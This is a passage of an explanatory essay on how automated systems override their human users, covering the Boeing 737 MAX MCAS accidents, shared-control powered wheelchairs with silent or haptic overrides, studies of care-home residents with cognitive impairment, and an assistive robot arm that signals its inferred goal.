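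The Lion Air captain responded quickly enough with the column. But he did not use the trim switches until ten seconds into the first activation and eight seconds into the second, and neither pilot began the runaway procedure. Boeing had assumed that noticing a force was almost the same as knowing what to do about it.

The simulator tests could not have exposed this mistake. Boeing made the simulated stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the false sensor reading that could trigger it. The test pilots therefore had to interpret a spinning trim wheel, a heavier column and a sinking nose without the other alarms the false reading would have set off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated MCAS activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to trim each one out.

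These judgements affected the design. Boeing rated an unintended activation as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic". It kept that rating in 2016, when it increased how far the system could move the stabilizer at low speed from about 0.6° to 2.5°. That rating did not require the more rigorous analyses that, according to KNKT, could have identified the danger of relying on one sensor.

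The FAA did not fully understand MCAS either. It set up a panel with NASA and foreign regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), which published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel found the FAA knew too little about how MCAS worked, and had too limited a role in overseeing it, to assess Boeing's proposals properly.

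### Competing alarms

On Lion Air 610, the false reading set off the stick shaker and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. Warnings also appeared about the take-off settings, the automatic brakes and the pressure in the system that gives the column its feel. At 6:23:08 the low-speed and high-speed warning markings met on the captain's speed display. Meanwhile, air traffic control gave the crew eight heading changes. Declaring an emergency would have given the crew priority, but they did not declare one.

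Several of these signals indicated an airspeed problem, so the crew turned to the airspeed checklist. None indicated a problem with the stabilizer. The stick shaker was actively misleading, because it falsely warned that the nose was too high while MCAS was pushing it down. With a stick pusher, a vibration followed by a push would have made sense as one sequence, but these pilots had not heard of MCAS, which acted after the vibration.

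Boeing had intended every MAX to display the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by 10° or more for ten seconds. By mistake, the software showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which about 20% of airlines had chosen and Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020. The message would not have named MCAS, but KNKT concluded that it would probably have led the previous crew to report the disagreement and the engineers to find the faulty sensor.

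The NTSB warned that competing alerts can narrow pilots' attention and delay their response. It compared the accidents with the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of failure messages did not help the crew diagnose blocked speed sensors. In seven recommendations, it called for manufacturers to consider every alarm a failure could set off, and for aircraft to show pilots which action to take first. Adding signals would not show pilots what to do first unless the aircraft also ranked them.

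### Repairs, maintenance and crew

MCAS was not the only cause. A workshop in Florida had repaired the sensor, and investigators showed that one wrong switch setting on its test equipment could have introduced an error without anyone noticing. The engineer who fitted the sensor in Denpasar did not record the readings from the installation test, and photographs he supplied as evidence came from a different aircraft. The installation test revealed the error when Boeing and the NTSB repeated it with a sensor that was 33° out.

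The captain of the previous flight did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches in the maintenance log. An engineer in Jakarta therefore worked on the speed and altitude systems, and the next crew took off without knowing what had happened.

The crew of flight 610 also made mistakes. The first officer began reading the airspeed checklist nearly four minutes after the captain first asked for the procedure, and his training records noted earlier difficulties with checklists and manual flying. The captain handed over control without explaining that the aircraft needed constant trimming. KNKT could not determine whether the captain was overloaded, was unaware of how much he was trimming, or expected the first officer to notice. He may have adapted to MCAS without recognising a pattern he could describe, much as the pedestrians adjusted to a robot in a corridor without forming a clear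 opinion of it.

MCAS would not have been legible even to a more capable crew, which might have saved the aircraft. The crew that survived took several minutes to work out how to stop it.

### Ethiopian Airlines 302

The second crew had more information, because on 7 November 2018 the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches. On 10 March 2019, shortly after flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5°, 59.2° above the right one. The captain's column shook, and after the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds.

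The captain reversed part of this movement. After a second activation, the pilots discussed the cutout switches and then apparently used them. This suggests the directive helped, although pilots also knew the switches from the older runaway procedure.

Cutting the motor's power was the right way to override MCAS, but it only stopped further movement. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling, and they had also lost their own electric trim. They reported that trimming by hand was not working. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief nose-up trim commands, which suggests that they had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft pitched down.

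Investigators disagree about how much weight to give the crew's actions. The Ethiopian authorities' final report blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), and American and French investigators criticised it. The NTSB (2023) argued that the report paid too little attention to human performance.

### The redesign

The MAX stayed grounded worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. Boeing changed the software so that MCAS activates only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter with the column. It also revised the manuals and training, and committed to making the missing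 "AOA DISAGREE" message work.

Most of these changes make MCAS less dangerous but no easier to recognise. The limit on its movement does the most to help a pilot counter it, because a pilot who does not know why the nose is dropping will still pull back, and pulling back is now enough to keep the aircraft level. Only the training and the restored message help the pilot work out why the nose is dropping.

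## How a shared-control wheelchair overrides the joystick

On a wheelchair that blends the user's commands with its own, the joystick feels the same whether or not the chair is following the user's command. The user lacks even the clue that pilots got from MCAS, which made the control column heavier, though they did not know why. Haptic shared control instead uses a motorised joystick that pushes against the user's hand before the chair changes course.

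Vander Poorten, Demeester and colleagues, in *Powered Wheelchair Navigation Assistance through Kinematically Correct Environmental Haptic Feedback*, argue for a motorised joystick that gives the user haptic feedback. They point out that without such feedback, users understand a shared-control decision only after the chair has moved, which is frustrating if the help isn't what they expected. Xi and Shino (2020), in *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation*, quote a definition under which shared control requires the user to understand what the machine is doing. Their own chair may not meet that definition. It mixes the joystick's command with a planner's, using separate weights for speed and turning, and a learning program keeps adjusting both weights, so a user would find it hard to learn from experience how the chair responds.

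### Driving towards a wall

Suppose a user holds the stick 3 cm forward, which commands 0.3 metres per second, and there is a wall ahead. In the silent design, the software starts to slow the chair 45 cm from the wall and stops it at 15 cm. In the other design, the stick normally takes 1.5 newtons to hold, and it stiffens over the same 30 cm according to Vander Poorten and colleagues' rule:

stiffness = k_min + (k_max − k_min) × (d_max − d) ÷ (d_max − d_min)

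Here d is how far the chair can travel on its present course before it hits something. The stiffness stays at k_min when d is above d_max, and at k_max when d is below d_min. With invented values of 50 and 450 newtons per metre for the two stiffnesses, the designs compare as follows:

| Distance from the wall | Silent design: speed with the stick held 3 cm forward | Motorised joystick: force needed to hold the stick there and keep moving at 0.3 m/s |
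|---|---|---|
| 45 cm | 0.3 m/s | 1.5 N |
| 35 cm | 0.2 m/s | 5.5 N |
| 25 cm | 0.1 m/s | 9.5 N |
| 15 cm | 0 | 13.5 N |

In the silent design, the chair loses a third of its speed in about 0.4 seconds, and the user feels nothing in her hand. With the motorised joystick, by 35 cm she needs more than three times the usual force to hold the stick in place. If she pushes that hard, the chair still moves at 0.3 metres per second. If she keeps pushing with only 1.5 newtons, the stick moves her hand back, which slows the chair to about 0.05 metres per second by 25 cm.

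The motorised joystick lets her drive into the wall if she pushes hard enough, but it gives her little time to decide. At a steady 0.3 metres per second, she would hit the wall 1.5 seconds after the stick began to stiffen. She also needs a reasonably strong hand, since 13.5 newtons is about the weight of a 1.4 kg bag. Vander Poorten and colleagues note that many wheelchair users tire easily and cannot apply large forces.

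A push straight back shows only that something is in the way. In another of Vander Poorten and colleagues' modes, the joystick also pushes sideways, towards directions in which the chair could travel further. Because an ordinary powered wheelchair cannot slide sideways, the program calculates how far the chair could travel along the curve produced by each of 144 joystick directions. Earlier haptic joysticks mostly pushed away from the obstacle itself, so they could resist a turn that would have missed it. A user who often felt needless resistance would have reason to ignore the stick. The new method guided a driver along a corridor of cardboard boxes, but only one person tried it.

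### A silent override on three circuits

*SWADAPT1* (Leblong, Fraudet and colleagues, 2021) reports the best test of the silent design. The wheelchair's software combines the joystick's command with speed limits that it calculates from distance sensors around the chair. The chair stops about 15 cm from an obstacle if it approaches head-on, and steers around it if it approaches at an angle.

Twenty-three regular wheelchair users with neurological conditions drove three circuits of increasing difficulty, three times with the assistance on and three times with it off. The hardest circuit included a narrow corridor, a simulated lift and a moving obstacle. The chair was 62 cm wide and the tightest passage 75 cm, which left 6.5 cm on each side.

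| Circuit | People who collided, without and with assistance | Average collisions, without and with | Average time, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 and 6 | 0.65 and 0.30 | 85.1 s and 87.0 s |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 0.04 and 0 | 102.1 s and 102.0 s |
| 3 | 14 and 9 | 2.00 and 0.65 | 173.5 s and 178.8 s |

On the hardest circuit, 61% of the users collided with something without assistance and 39% with it. The paper gives two p-values for this result, 0.038 beside the percentages in the abstract and 0.028 beside the average number of collisions in the results section. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the individual results support only the fall in the number of collisions. Nine people collided only without assistance and four only with it, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time. The number of collisions fell from 46 without assistance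 to 15 with it. Four drivers had 25 of the 46 collisions and only two of the 15.

According to the abstract, the assistance also did not reduce speed, but the results show slightly longer times with it. The difference was statistically significant on the first and third circuits. On the third, it was about five seconds, or 3%, which is a small delay given the reduction in collisions.

Neither the drivers nor the assessors knew when the assistance was on. This required a silent override, because a joystick that pushed back would have revealed the assistance. The drivers' ratings of mental effort and ease of use did not differ significantly with and without assistance, so perhaps they barely noticed the corrections. Leblong and colleagues did not test whether the drivers could tell when the assistance was on.

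Five participants had more collisions on the hardest circuit with assistance than without. This could be chance, or unexpected corrections may have disrupted their driving. For safety, the researchers chose only competent drivers, so the study doesn't show how the chair would suit people who struggle to drive.

Releasing the joystick stops the chair, as on an ordinary powered wheelchair. The user can therefore halt a manoeuvre she dislikes, but she cannot make the chair carry out one that the software has blocked. If the software has stopped the chair 15 cm from a wall, pushing the joystick harder does not move the chair any closer.

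The chair can also override the joystick by steering. In *Driving Assistance System with Obstacle Avoidance for Electric Wheelchairs*, researchers held the joystick forward and to the right beside the corner of a wall. The chair began to turn right, swung left when its sensors detected the wall, turned right again once the way was clear, and swung away when they detected the wall again. A user would have felt the chair weave while her hand stayed still. Letting go of the joystick would have stopped the weaving, but it would not have taken her around the corner.

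### Joysticks that push back

Marchal-Crespo, Furumasu and Reinkensmeyer (2010), in *A robotic wheelchair trainer*, used a motorised joystick to teach children to drive. Their chair, ROLY, used a camera to track a black line on the floor while the child chased a small robot along it. The joystick's motor acted like a spring, pushing the stick sideways with up to 14.5 newtons of force toward the position that would keep the chair on the line, while the child controlled the speed.

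The program steadily weakened the spring to about a fifth of its initial strength over seven and a half minutes, so the child could overpower it more and more easily. Twenty-two non-disabled children aged 3 to 9 took part, and half trained with the guidance. One child in the guided group stopped because of fear. After the guidance ended, the remaining ten had reduced their steering errors significantly more than the children who had trained without it (p = 0.031).

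An eight-year-old girl with cerebral palsy also steered better after training. She improved by a greater percentage than the other children, though the researchers had adapted the camera and joystick for her. Her speed improved no more than theirs, perhaps because the joystick guided only her steering.

These results show that children can learn from a force in the hand, but not that they understood it as an objection. ROLY also overrode them in two other ways. If a child left the line to take a short cut, the chair halved its speed and the joystick vibrated, to help the child connect the two. If infrared sensors detected an obstacle, the chair stopped without applying force to the stick. Vibration is a simple way to mark an override that happens in software, and a designer could add it to the obstacle stop.

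*Model-based shared control approach for a power wheelchair driving assistance system* (Nguyen, Sentouh and colleagues, 2023) describes a motorized joystick with an explicit rule for when to yield to the user. In normal driving, the joystick supplies about half the force needed to move the stick. If the software predicts a collision within the next 1 to 1.5 seconds, the joystick instead pushes towards a nearby safe combination of speed and direction. If the user and the joystick then push in opposite directions for 1.5 seconds, with forces that differ by more than 0.2 newtons, the software treats this as a disagreement and goes back to helping the user.

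In the wall example, that rule could take effect too late. At 0.3 metres per second, the chair covers 45 cm in 1.5 seconds, so a user who kept up her speed would reach the wall just as the joystick gave way. She can overrule the joystick before a collision only if its push has already slowed the chair, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' simulator test.

Their test also shows the danger of treating persistence as informed consent. They added an obstacle that the software could detect but the participant could not see. The joystick pushed towards another path, but the participant had no apparent reason to turn and kept pushing until it gave way. Nguyen and colleagues count this as a success because the user made the final decision. But the participant insisted only because they couldn't see the obstacle, and the sudden drop in force could easily have felt like a signal that the path was clear.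 The system might also register a muscle spasm lasting 1.5 seconds as a decision.

### Whether drivers can use the force

In *Design of a haptic guidance solution for assisted power wheelchair navigation*, four able-bodied people drove a wheelchair around an obstacle course and had significantly fewer collisions when the joystick gave force feedback. *Haptic control for powered wheelchair driving assistance* (2015) reports that force feedback also generally helped people in a simulator, but that their driving styles differed greatly.

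Older drivers may need more feedback than force on the joystick. Yoon, Kumar and Hur (2017), in *Synergistic Effects on the Elderly People's Motor Control by Wearable Skin-Stretch Device*, had 15 people with an average age of 73 drive a virtual wheelchair past obstacles. Compared with no feedback, neither force on the joystick nor a band that stretched the skin of the forearm in the direction they should steer made their driving significantly safer on its own. With both, participants completed more of the task successfully, kept further from obstacles and stayed closer to the recommended path. Designers should therefore not assume that a force an engineer can feel will help every user.

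Users can also feel resistance in the wheels instead of a joystick. *A prototype power assist wheelchair that provides for obstacle detection and avoidance* (Simpson, LoPresti and colleagues, 2005) describes a chair for blind people who push the wheels by hand. Motors in the hubs make the wheels harder to turn as the chair gets closer to an obstacle. Four blindfolded people and one blind person tried it.

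Vibrating armbands suit people who cannot safely handle a joystick that moves by itself. In tests with people driving wheelchairs, the armbands cut collisions by 49% compared with no cue. A vibration cannot hold the chair back, so the user stays in full control. Continuous vibration can be uncomfortable, though, and Nguyen and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which an armband failed to guide a driver around obstacles for that reason.

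A short vibration could instead warn the user of an override before the chair makes it. *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* describes a 2025 system for a passenger who is not driving. The chair vibrates to show which way it will go around an obstacle, and the vibration ends just before the chair begins to turn. On a shared-control chair, the same warning would give the user a moment to let go of the joystick if she disagreed.

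### A recent chair without a signal

Newer software does not necessarily make an override easier to notice. *CoNav Chair* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a wheelchair that drives itself to a destination the user picks on a screen while she adjusts its path with a joystick. The more often she uses the joystick, the more weight the software gives to her path. Twenty-one adults without disabilities drove it along a corridor about 25 metres long, past whiteboards and inflatable dummies, twice in each of three modes.

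| Mode | Total collisions | Average time | Joystick use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 27 | 92.1 s | 61% |
| Autonomous | 158 | 72.8 s | None |
| Shared | 18 | 72.5 s | 14% |

Shared control was much safer than letting the chair drive itself, and faster than manual driving. But shared and manual driving did not differ significantly in collisions (p = 0.126). All participants also used the shared mode last, after four practice runs in the same corridor.

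Xu and colleagues describe no light, sound or force to signal that the software is changing the user's command. Several participants noticed a delay before the chair responded. One ended up "pushing the joystick more just to correct the direction", and others corrected too far and felt the chair jerk. Xu and colleagues attribute the delay to the hardware, but a user could not have distinguished it from an override, because in both cases the chair doesn't follow the joystick. Repeated corrections may make matters worse, because the software treats frequent joystick commands as a sign that the user wants more control.

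### Tables and doors

An obstacle stop is designed to prevent all contact, but wheelchair users often need to get very close to things or touch them. A user has to bring her knees under a table to eat at it, and she may push a door open with her footrests. If the chair always stops 15 cm short, she can't push the door, and a table leg in front of the sensors could keep her from reaching her plate. She cannot get closer until somebody moves the obstacle or turns the assistance off.

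Leblong and colleagues' hardest circuit included positioning the chair at a table. Overall driving-skill scores did not differ significantly with and without assistance, so the stop did not cause a general problem, but the scores do not show how close people got to the table.

A docking mode relaxes the stop so that the chair can approach a chosen object. The user might select this mode with a button, or the software might infer from her movements that she wants to dock. The chair can also dock itself, and Leblong and colleagues mention an earlier wheelchair that parked on a spoken command. Automatic docking spares the user a difficult manoeuvre, but it works only with objects the software can recognise.

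Vander Poorten and colleagues note that several smart wheelchairs switch automatically between modes for following walls, avoiding collisions and passing through doorways, and that users can become confused when the chair doesn't help in the way they expect. If a chair entered docking mode without a signal, a user who relied on it to stop 15 cm from a wall could hit the wall. If it failed to enter docking mode at a table, she would be stuck without knowing why. A click or a brief vibration in the joystick could signal the change.

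A motorised joystick might not need a separate mode. In an example from Vander Poorten and colleagues, a closed door leaves only a short path ahead, so the stick is stiff. If the user keeps pushing, the software could raise its estimate of how likely it is that she means to go that way, and reduce the stiffness. They proposed this as an extension and had not yet built it. A chair with an ordinary joystick could do something similar by slowing near obstacles without stopping completely. At 0.05 metres per second, it would cover the last 15 cm in three seconds and touch the door gently.

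Letting the user overrule the chair by persisting is reasonable at a door or a table, where the worst outcome is a slow bump, but not at a step down, so the software would have to distinguish between the two. The chair in *SWADAPT1* could not, because its sensors detect only obstacles that stick up from the ground. It would have driven over the edge without slowing, and a user who trusted its stops might have taken the lack of one as a sign that the way was clear.

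## What wheelchair users with cognitive impairment said about being overridden

Leblong and colleagues tested their chair on competent drivers, who could also manage without its help. But many people with dementia may be too weak to push a manual wheelchair, and therapists often consider them unsafe in a powered one because they have trouble with attention, memory or judging distances. They may have to choose between a powered chair that overrides them and no powered chair at all.

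This affects many people. *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that 60% to 80% of long-term care residents have dementia. Commercial products are also appearing, such as LUCI, an add-on for powered wheelchairs that uses cameras, infrared, ultrasound and radar to avoid collisions and drops, and can alert family and carers. The trade magazine Mobility Management reports hopes that LUCI will allow some people to use powered chairs who would not have qualified for one before.

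### Ten residents and three kinds of help

Viswanathan and colleagues recruited ten residents of three care homes in British Columbia, aged 62 to 98, all with mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Three already drove powered chairs. Five of the other seven had failed to qualify for one.

It was a Wizard-of-Oz study, in which a researcher standing out of the way controlled the chair with a wireless game controller. The researchers told participants about him before each session, but several spoke as if the chair were acting by itself. It had three modes:

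| Mode | What the chair did | What the user heard and felt |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safety | Slowed within 60 cm of an obstacle and stopped at 30 cm | "Slowing down" or "Stopping", with vibration in the joystick |
| Steering correction | Steered away from an obstacle at 30 cm, usually without slowing | "Turning away", with vibration; spoken directions if the user left the route |
| Automatic | Drove the whole way | "Driving in auto mode" at the start |

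Each resident used a lift, parked under a table, backed into a space between two chairs, drove along a hallway and steered through an obstacle course. They did each task three times in each mode, for a total of 45 trials each.

None of the modes let residents overrule the chair when it stopped for an obstacle. They could drive away from the obstacle but not towards it. If the obstacle was the table or parking place they were supposed to reach, the chair moved slowly forward. In automatic mode, they could halt the chair by pulling the joystick back or asking the researcher. The study therefore shows what residents thought of being overridden, but not how they would use the ability to overrule the chair.

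### Which override they preferred

After each task, the residents ranked the modes, which gave 50 comparisons for each pair:

| Modes compared | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No clear preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering correction and basic safety | 56% | 18% | 26% |
| Steering correction and automatic | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Automatic and basic safety | 52% | 36% | 12% |

The odds of choosing steering correction were 2.14 times those of choosing basic safety and 1.79 times those of choosing automatic. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between automatic and basic safety was not. No task showed a significant difference on its own. The 50 comparisons came from only ten people, so they are weaker evidence than 50 comparisons from different people.

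Viswanathan and colleagues conclude that people may be willing to give up some control of their direction to keep moving. This makes designing a refusal harder. Users clearly preferred a steering correction, which they could more easily miss, to a plain stop, which is the closest of the three options to a refusal. The researchers note that people may not always have felt the chair correct their steering, so the correction may have been popular partly because it was less noticeable, although the chair also announced it aloud.

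Preferences depended on the task. On the obstacle course, 80% preferred steering correction to automatic driving. In the hallway, half preferred automatic driving and 20% preferred steering correction. One resident pointed out that people made the hallway trip most often.

At the table, automatic driving and basic safety tied at 40% each. As the automatic chair drove them slowly towards the table's edge, some residents waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached out to tap the table. The chair was on the right course, but they could not tell that it would stop in time. Slowing visibly well before the table might have reassured them, though some wanted to stop even before the chair reached its slowest speed.

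### "Even if it was the wrong thing"

One woman wanted the chair to go where she wished "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it did not hurt anyone. She admitted that "my judgment isn't always good", was often confused and disoriented, and had failed an earlier driving assessment. She thought the chair should take over from people who were dizzy or wandering, or who had poor judgement, and she liked the basic safety mode partly because it "protects people from me in the chair".

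These views are consistent because she was distinguishing a wrong turn, which might delay her by a few minutes, from a collision that could injure someone. Her preferences also changed as she gained confidence. She favoured automatic driving after her first session but later preferred the two modes that left more of the driving to her.

A man with poor eyesight made a similar distinction. He thought the chair judged depth better than he did, and he valued its help in tight spots and unfamiliar places. But he objected when the recorded voice told him to turn back, explaining that "sometimes I would like to go my own way".

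Other residents were glad to hand over control. One woman, who called herself lazy, would have used the automatic mode all day. Another wanted it when she was tired or sore, and a third imagined it taking her uphill through the care home to visit a friend. A man with Parkinson's disease said he would depend on it to reach the dining room when his symptoms made moving difficult, but would otherwise rather drive himself.

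All ten users said at some point that they preferred driving themselves, even with safety features, to being driven. One woman often fell asleep in automatic mode and worried that she would forget how to drive if she always used it.

### What the stops and vibrations conveyed

Some residents understood the joystick's vibration as a general warning. One called it a "caution indicator", and another took it to mean "just watch out, something coming". *CPSC 543 Project*, a student project page, describes such a signal from an earlier study, in which a vibration motor below the joystick showed users whether the chair was changing their command but gave no guidance about direction.

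The best evidence that the chair's movement alone could convey an objection comes from a woman who already drove a powered chair. She generally wanted a smoother ride but found the abrupt stops and starts useful. "I like that it lets me know that I am doing something wrong", she said, adding that the chair "kind of hesitates". She was tired of the recorded voice and felt no need for an explanation. However, she had heard the voice many times by then and may have learned from it what the jerks meant.

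The voice explained very little. A user who heard "Stopping" could already feel the chair stop, and she did not learn what it had detected or how she could object. Three residents wanted to know more about where the obstacle was and which way to steer. The man with Parkinson's disease complained that the basic safety mode left him to find a clear path by trial and error. Steering correction also confused him while he was backing into a space, until a researcher explained it. These trials compared chairs that announced their actions, so they do not show how people would have responded to a chair that gave its reasons.

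An earlier wheelchair came closer to overriding its users without words. *Navigation and Obstacle Avoidance Help (NOAH) for Older Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (Viswanathan, Little and colleagues) describes six care-home residents, aged 66 to 97, who drove the chair through a maze of foam boards. A recorded voice gave directions to the exit, but when the chair detected an obstacle, it stopped and blocked further movement in that direction, with no spoken explanation.

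The stops confused some of the residents, and a few were frustrated and wanted a justification. One man said, "It's not going where I'm telling it to go", which could describe a fault such as a loose cable as well as an override. An 86-year-old woman noticed a difference, finding the chair "regulated" when the system was on and "responsive" when it was off, but she still appreciated being told why it stopped.

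A researcher had explained the stops in a training session and taught the residents how to back away and go around an obstacle. Evidently, the explanation did not satisfy everyone when the chair later stopped. This is a particular problem for people with poor short-term memory, who cannot rely on training as a guide-dog handler does. The study had six participants and no comparison with a spoken explanation, so it cannot show how much words would have helped, but it offers little support for doing without them.

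### Sound, light and touch together

Wang, Kontos and colleagues, in *Qualitative Methods in Power Wheelchair Design for Older Adults with Dementia*, describe two chairs with different signals. The first had a skirt that detected contact with obstacles, and lights that showed the user which way to move. Only two of the six residents who tried it could operate it. Of the others, one did not seem to understand obstacles and another had trouble starting and planning movements, so both needed constant prompting. The lights were evidently not enough for these two, and Wang and colleagues doubted whether even a better system would let them benefit from a powered chair.

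The researchers then simulated a chair that combined sound, light and touch. Five residents with mild to moderate impairment drove it in six sessions, and four wanted one like it. Three found all the signals helpful, and sound seemed to be the overall favourite.

Wang and colleagues observed that touch effectively guided people away from obstacles. But one woman did not notice it, and another resident found it too controlling and wanted a warning before the chair came to a full stop. A stronger touch signal might help the first resident but would probably annoy the second. An earlier warning might suit both, particularly if it included sound.

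Sound did better in the care home, but *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* summarises experiments in which car drivers reacted faster to touch than to sound, including when they were warned that they were leaving their lane or might hit the car in front. In one experiment, drivers also found touch easier to understand. The difference could arise because a driver may need only to notice such a warning and react, whereas a resident with memory loss has to remember what a vibration means. Nobody has compared the two groups directly.

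Spoken advice does not always work either. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* (How, Wang and Mihailidis, 2013) tested a chair that stopped at an obstacle. If the obstacle was still there about two seconds later, the chair played advice such as "try turning left" and repeated it every five seconds. Users therefore felt the stop well before they heard any advice.

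Five people enrolled, but only two finished. A 69-year-old with mild impairment followed 76.5% of the correct prompts, and a 62-year-old with moderate impairment followed 56.4%. Even these figures may be too high. A prompt counted as followed if any of the next three joystick movements went in the suggested direction, so someone trying directions at random would often have been counted as following it.

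Both users were more satisfied with the chair's safety when the system was on. On a scale from 1 to 5, their ratings rose from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 5. The first user's rating for ease of use rose from 1 to 3, while the second gave it a 5 both times. Both found the driving less demanding with the system on, though neither finished the course faster. They had both driven without the system first, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

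### Users without cognitive impairment

People without cognitive impairment also wanted to stay in control, so the residents' wish to do so was not simply a failure to recognise their own limitations. In *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers' Perspectives on Potential Intelligent Power Wheelchair Use*, Kairy, Rushton and colleagues (2014) interviewed 12 experienced users and four caregivers after showing them a four-minute video of a chair that could avoid obstacles, follow a route and follow a person.

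The users wanted to keep doing whatever they could still do themselves. A 25-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis said she would find it hard to trust a machine's reflexes over her own. A 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy thought the chair might react faster than he could if someone appeared round a corner, but feared that relying on it would make him lazy.

Some users asked for a sound when the chair was approaching an obstacle, and one man also wanted the chair to warn him of technical problems. Kairy and colleagues recommend both, with the obstacle sound optional. Separate signals would help with the difficulty the man in the foam maze had, because a user who heard the obstacle sound just before a stop would have less reason to suspect a fault.

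Half of the users would have used such a chair immediately, and three of the four caregivers thought the person they cared for would. One husband expected that he would no longer always have to go to the shops with his wife. With so few caregivers, the difference means little, but a caregiver may gain free time from an override that the user experiences as a loss of control.

### Whether a user with impaired judgement should be able to overrule the chair

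The best argument for letting these users overrule the chair is that they can be right when it is wrong. In the foam maze, the recorded voice directed a 97-year-old woman towards an obstacle that the camera had not detected. She had moderate cognitive impairment and very poor eyesight, but she exclaimed "no sense!" and did not obey. A man with the same cognitive score also ignored incorrect directions when he was sure of the way. The chair was only advising them, but if it had enforced those directions, they would have needed a way to overrule it.

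The users whom Kairy and colleagues interviewed described scraping their knuckles in doorways, breaking a shop window and being hit by vehicles, yet they were still driving their wheelchairs. A care-home resident who is never allowed to touch a door frame is held to a much stricter standard, which may be unfair, and she also loses the chance to learn from small mistakes.

However, the woman who rightly rejected the voice's directions averaged eight collisions per run when the chair did not stop her, compared with 1.4 with the system on. The obstacles were foam, and she might have been more careful around real ones, but a care-home corridor contains frail people who could break a hip. After one serious injury, the home might take the chair away, and she would lose far more freedom than she had lost through the override.

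Continuing to push the joystick after the chair stops is an especially poor sign of informed consent from these users. They may have forgotten why the chair stopped, or that it stopped at all, or they may be testing it. The man with Parkinson's disease deliberately drove at obstacles and passing staff to see whether the chair would intervene, and he trusted it more afterwards. Another resident also drove at obstacles because, she said, "I want confidence in the chair." If continued pushing had overridden the stop, their tests would have ended in collisions.

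A test of general cognitive ability would be a poor way to decide who may overrule the chair. In the maze, two residents with memory problems needed help with the route but rarely hit anything, even without assistance. Two others had excellent memories and always took the shortest route but had more collisions than most. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that finding the way and avoiding obstacles may be separate abilities. A resident could therefore have the final say about the route but not about obstacles, or the reverse.

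The two users who got lost but steered well were also keener to stay in control than those who were less confused. One of them insisted, "I want to be in control!" If a therapist judged them only by their confusion, the chair would restrict the people who minded it most, even though they could mostly avoid obstacles by themselves.

Ability can also change from day to day. Both people who completed How and colleagues' trial had one run with an unusual number of collisions, and the man with Parkinson's disease wanted different amounts of help depending on his symptoms. A therapist's setting that was right one day could be too permissive or too strict a few days later.

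The woman who wanted to go her own way "even if it was the wrong thing" suggested harm as a more practical limit. Her rule resembles Slavkovik and colleagues' verdicts on safety. The difficult cases are those where the resident herself is at risk. If a resident has the right to overrule a refusal only if she knows the reason for it, someone who cannot remember a warning long enough to weigh it would not have that right.

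If a wheelchair's limits were based on harm, the resident could choose where to go inside the home and override the chair's automatic stops at tables and doors, but not at people or steps. None of these researchers tested this. They could start with tables and doors, and as soon as a resident overrode a stop, ask what she had been trying to do, before she forgot.

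## An assistive arm that shows its guess and accepts a push as correction

An assistive robot arm can override its user even when it detects no danger, because its software has misread her. Suppose she steers the arm towards a tissue with a joystick, but the program infers that she wants the cup beside it. The arm keeps drifting towards the cup, and she has to steer against it. She may be unable to tell this mistake from a refusal. Users who compared several such systems for *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) complained that one "often resisted their inputs" and another "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal".

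The user can correct the arm only if she notices that its guess is wrong, and her correction lasts only if the arm changes its goal.

### Showing which object the arm is helping with

*Legible Shared Autonomy* describes a program that blends its own command with the user's, but chooses a command that also reveals which object it has inferred. For each movement the arm could make next, it calculates a score:

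score = log P(movement | inferred object) − log P(movement | closest rival)

P is the probability that a user who wanted that object would make that movement, assuming that people prefer to get closer to their goal with little effort. The closest rival is the other object that best explains the movement. A score of zero means that the movement suits both objects equally well. The program then picks the movement with the highest value of

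λ × score − distance left to the inferred object

where λ sets how much clarity matters. At λ = 0, the arm gives ordinary assistance. The original legibility model scored a whole path in advance, but this score needs only the next step, so the program can respond as the user moves the stick.

Suppose two boxes stand 8 cm apart, and the hand is 50 cm from the point midway between them. A 1 cm step straight towards one box also brings the hand 0.987 cm closer to the other, a difference of only 0.013 cm. If the step veers 30° away from the other box, the hand gets 0.86 cm closer to its target and 0.77 cm closer to the other box. The difference is then about 0.09 cm, which makes the score seven times as high, but the hand makes 14% less progress towards its target.

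The program also adjusts b, the user's share of control in the blending formula:

b = 0.6 − 0.4 × α × γ

Here α rises from 0 to 1 as the program's confidence in its guess rises from 60% to 100%, and γ rises from 0 to 1 as the distance to the object falls from 80% to 10% of the size of the workspace.

| Confidence in the guess | User's share at 80% of the workspace or further | At 45% | At 10% or closer |
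|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or less | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
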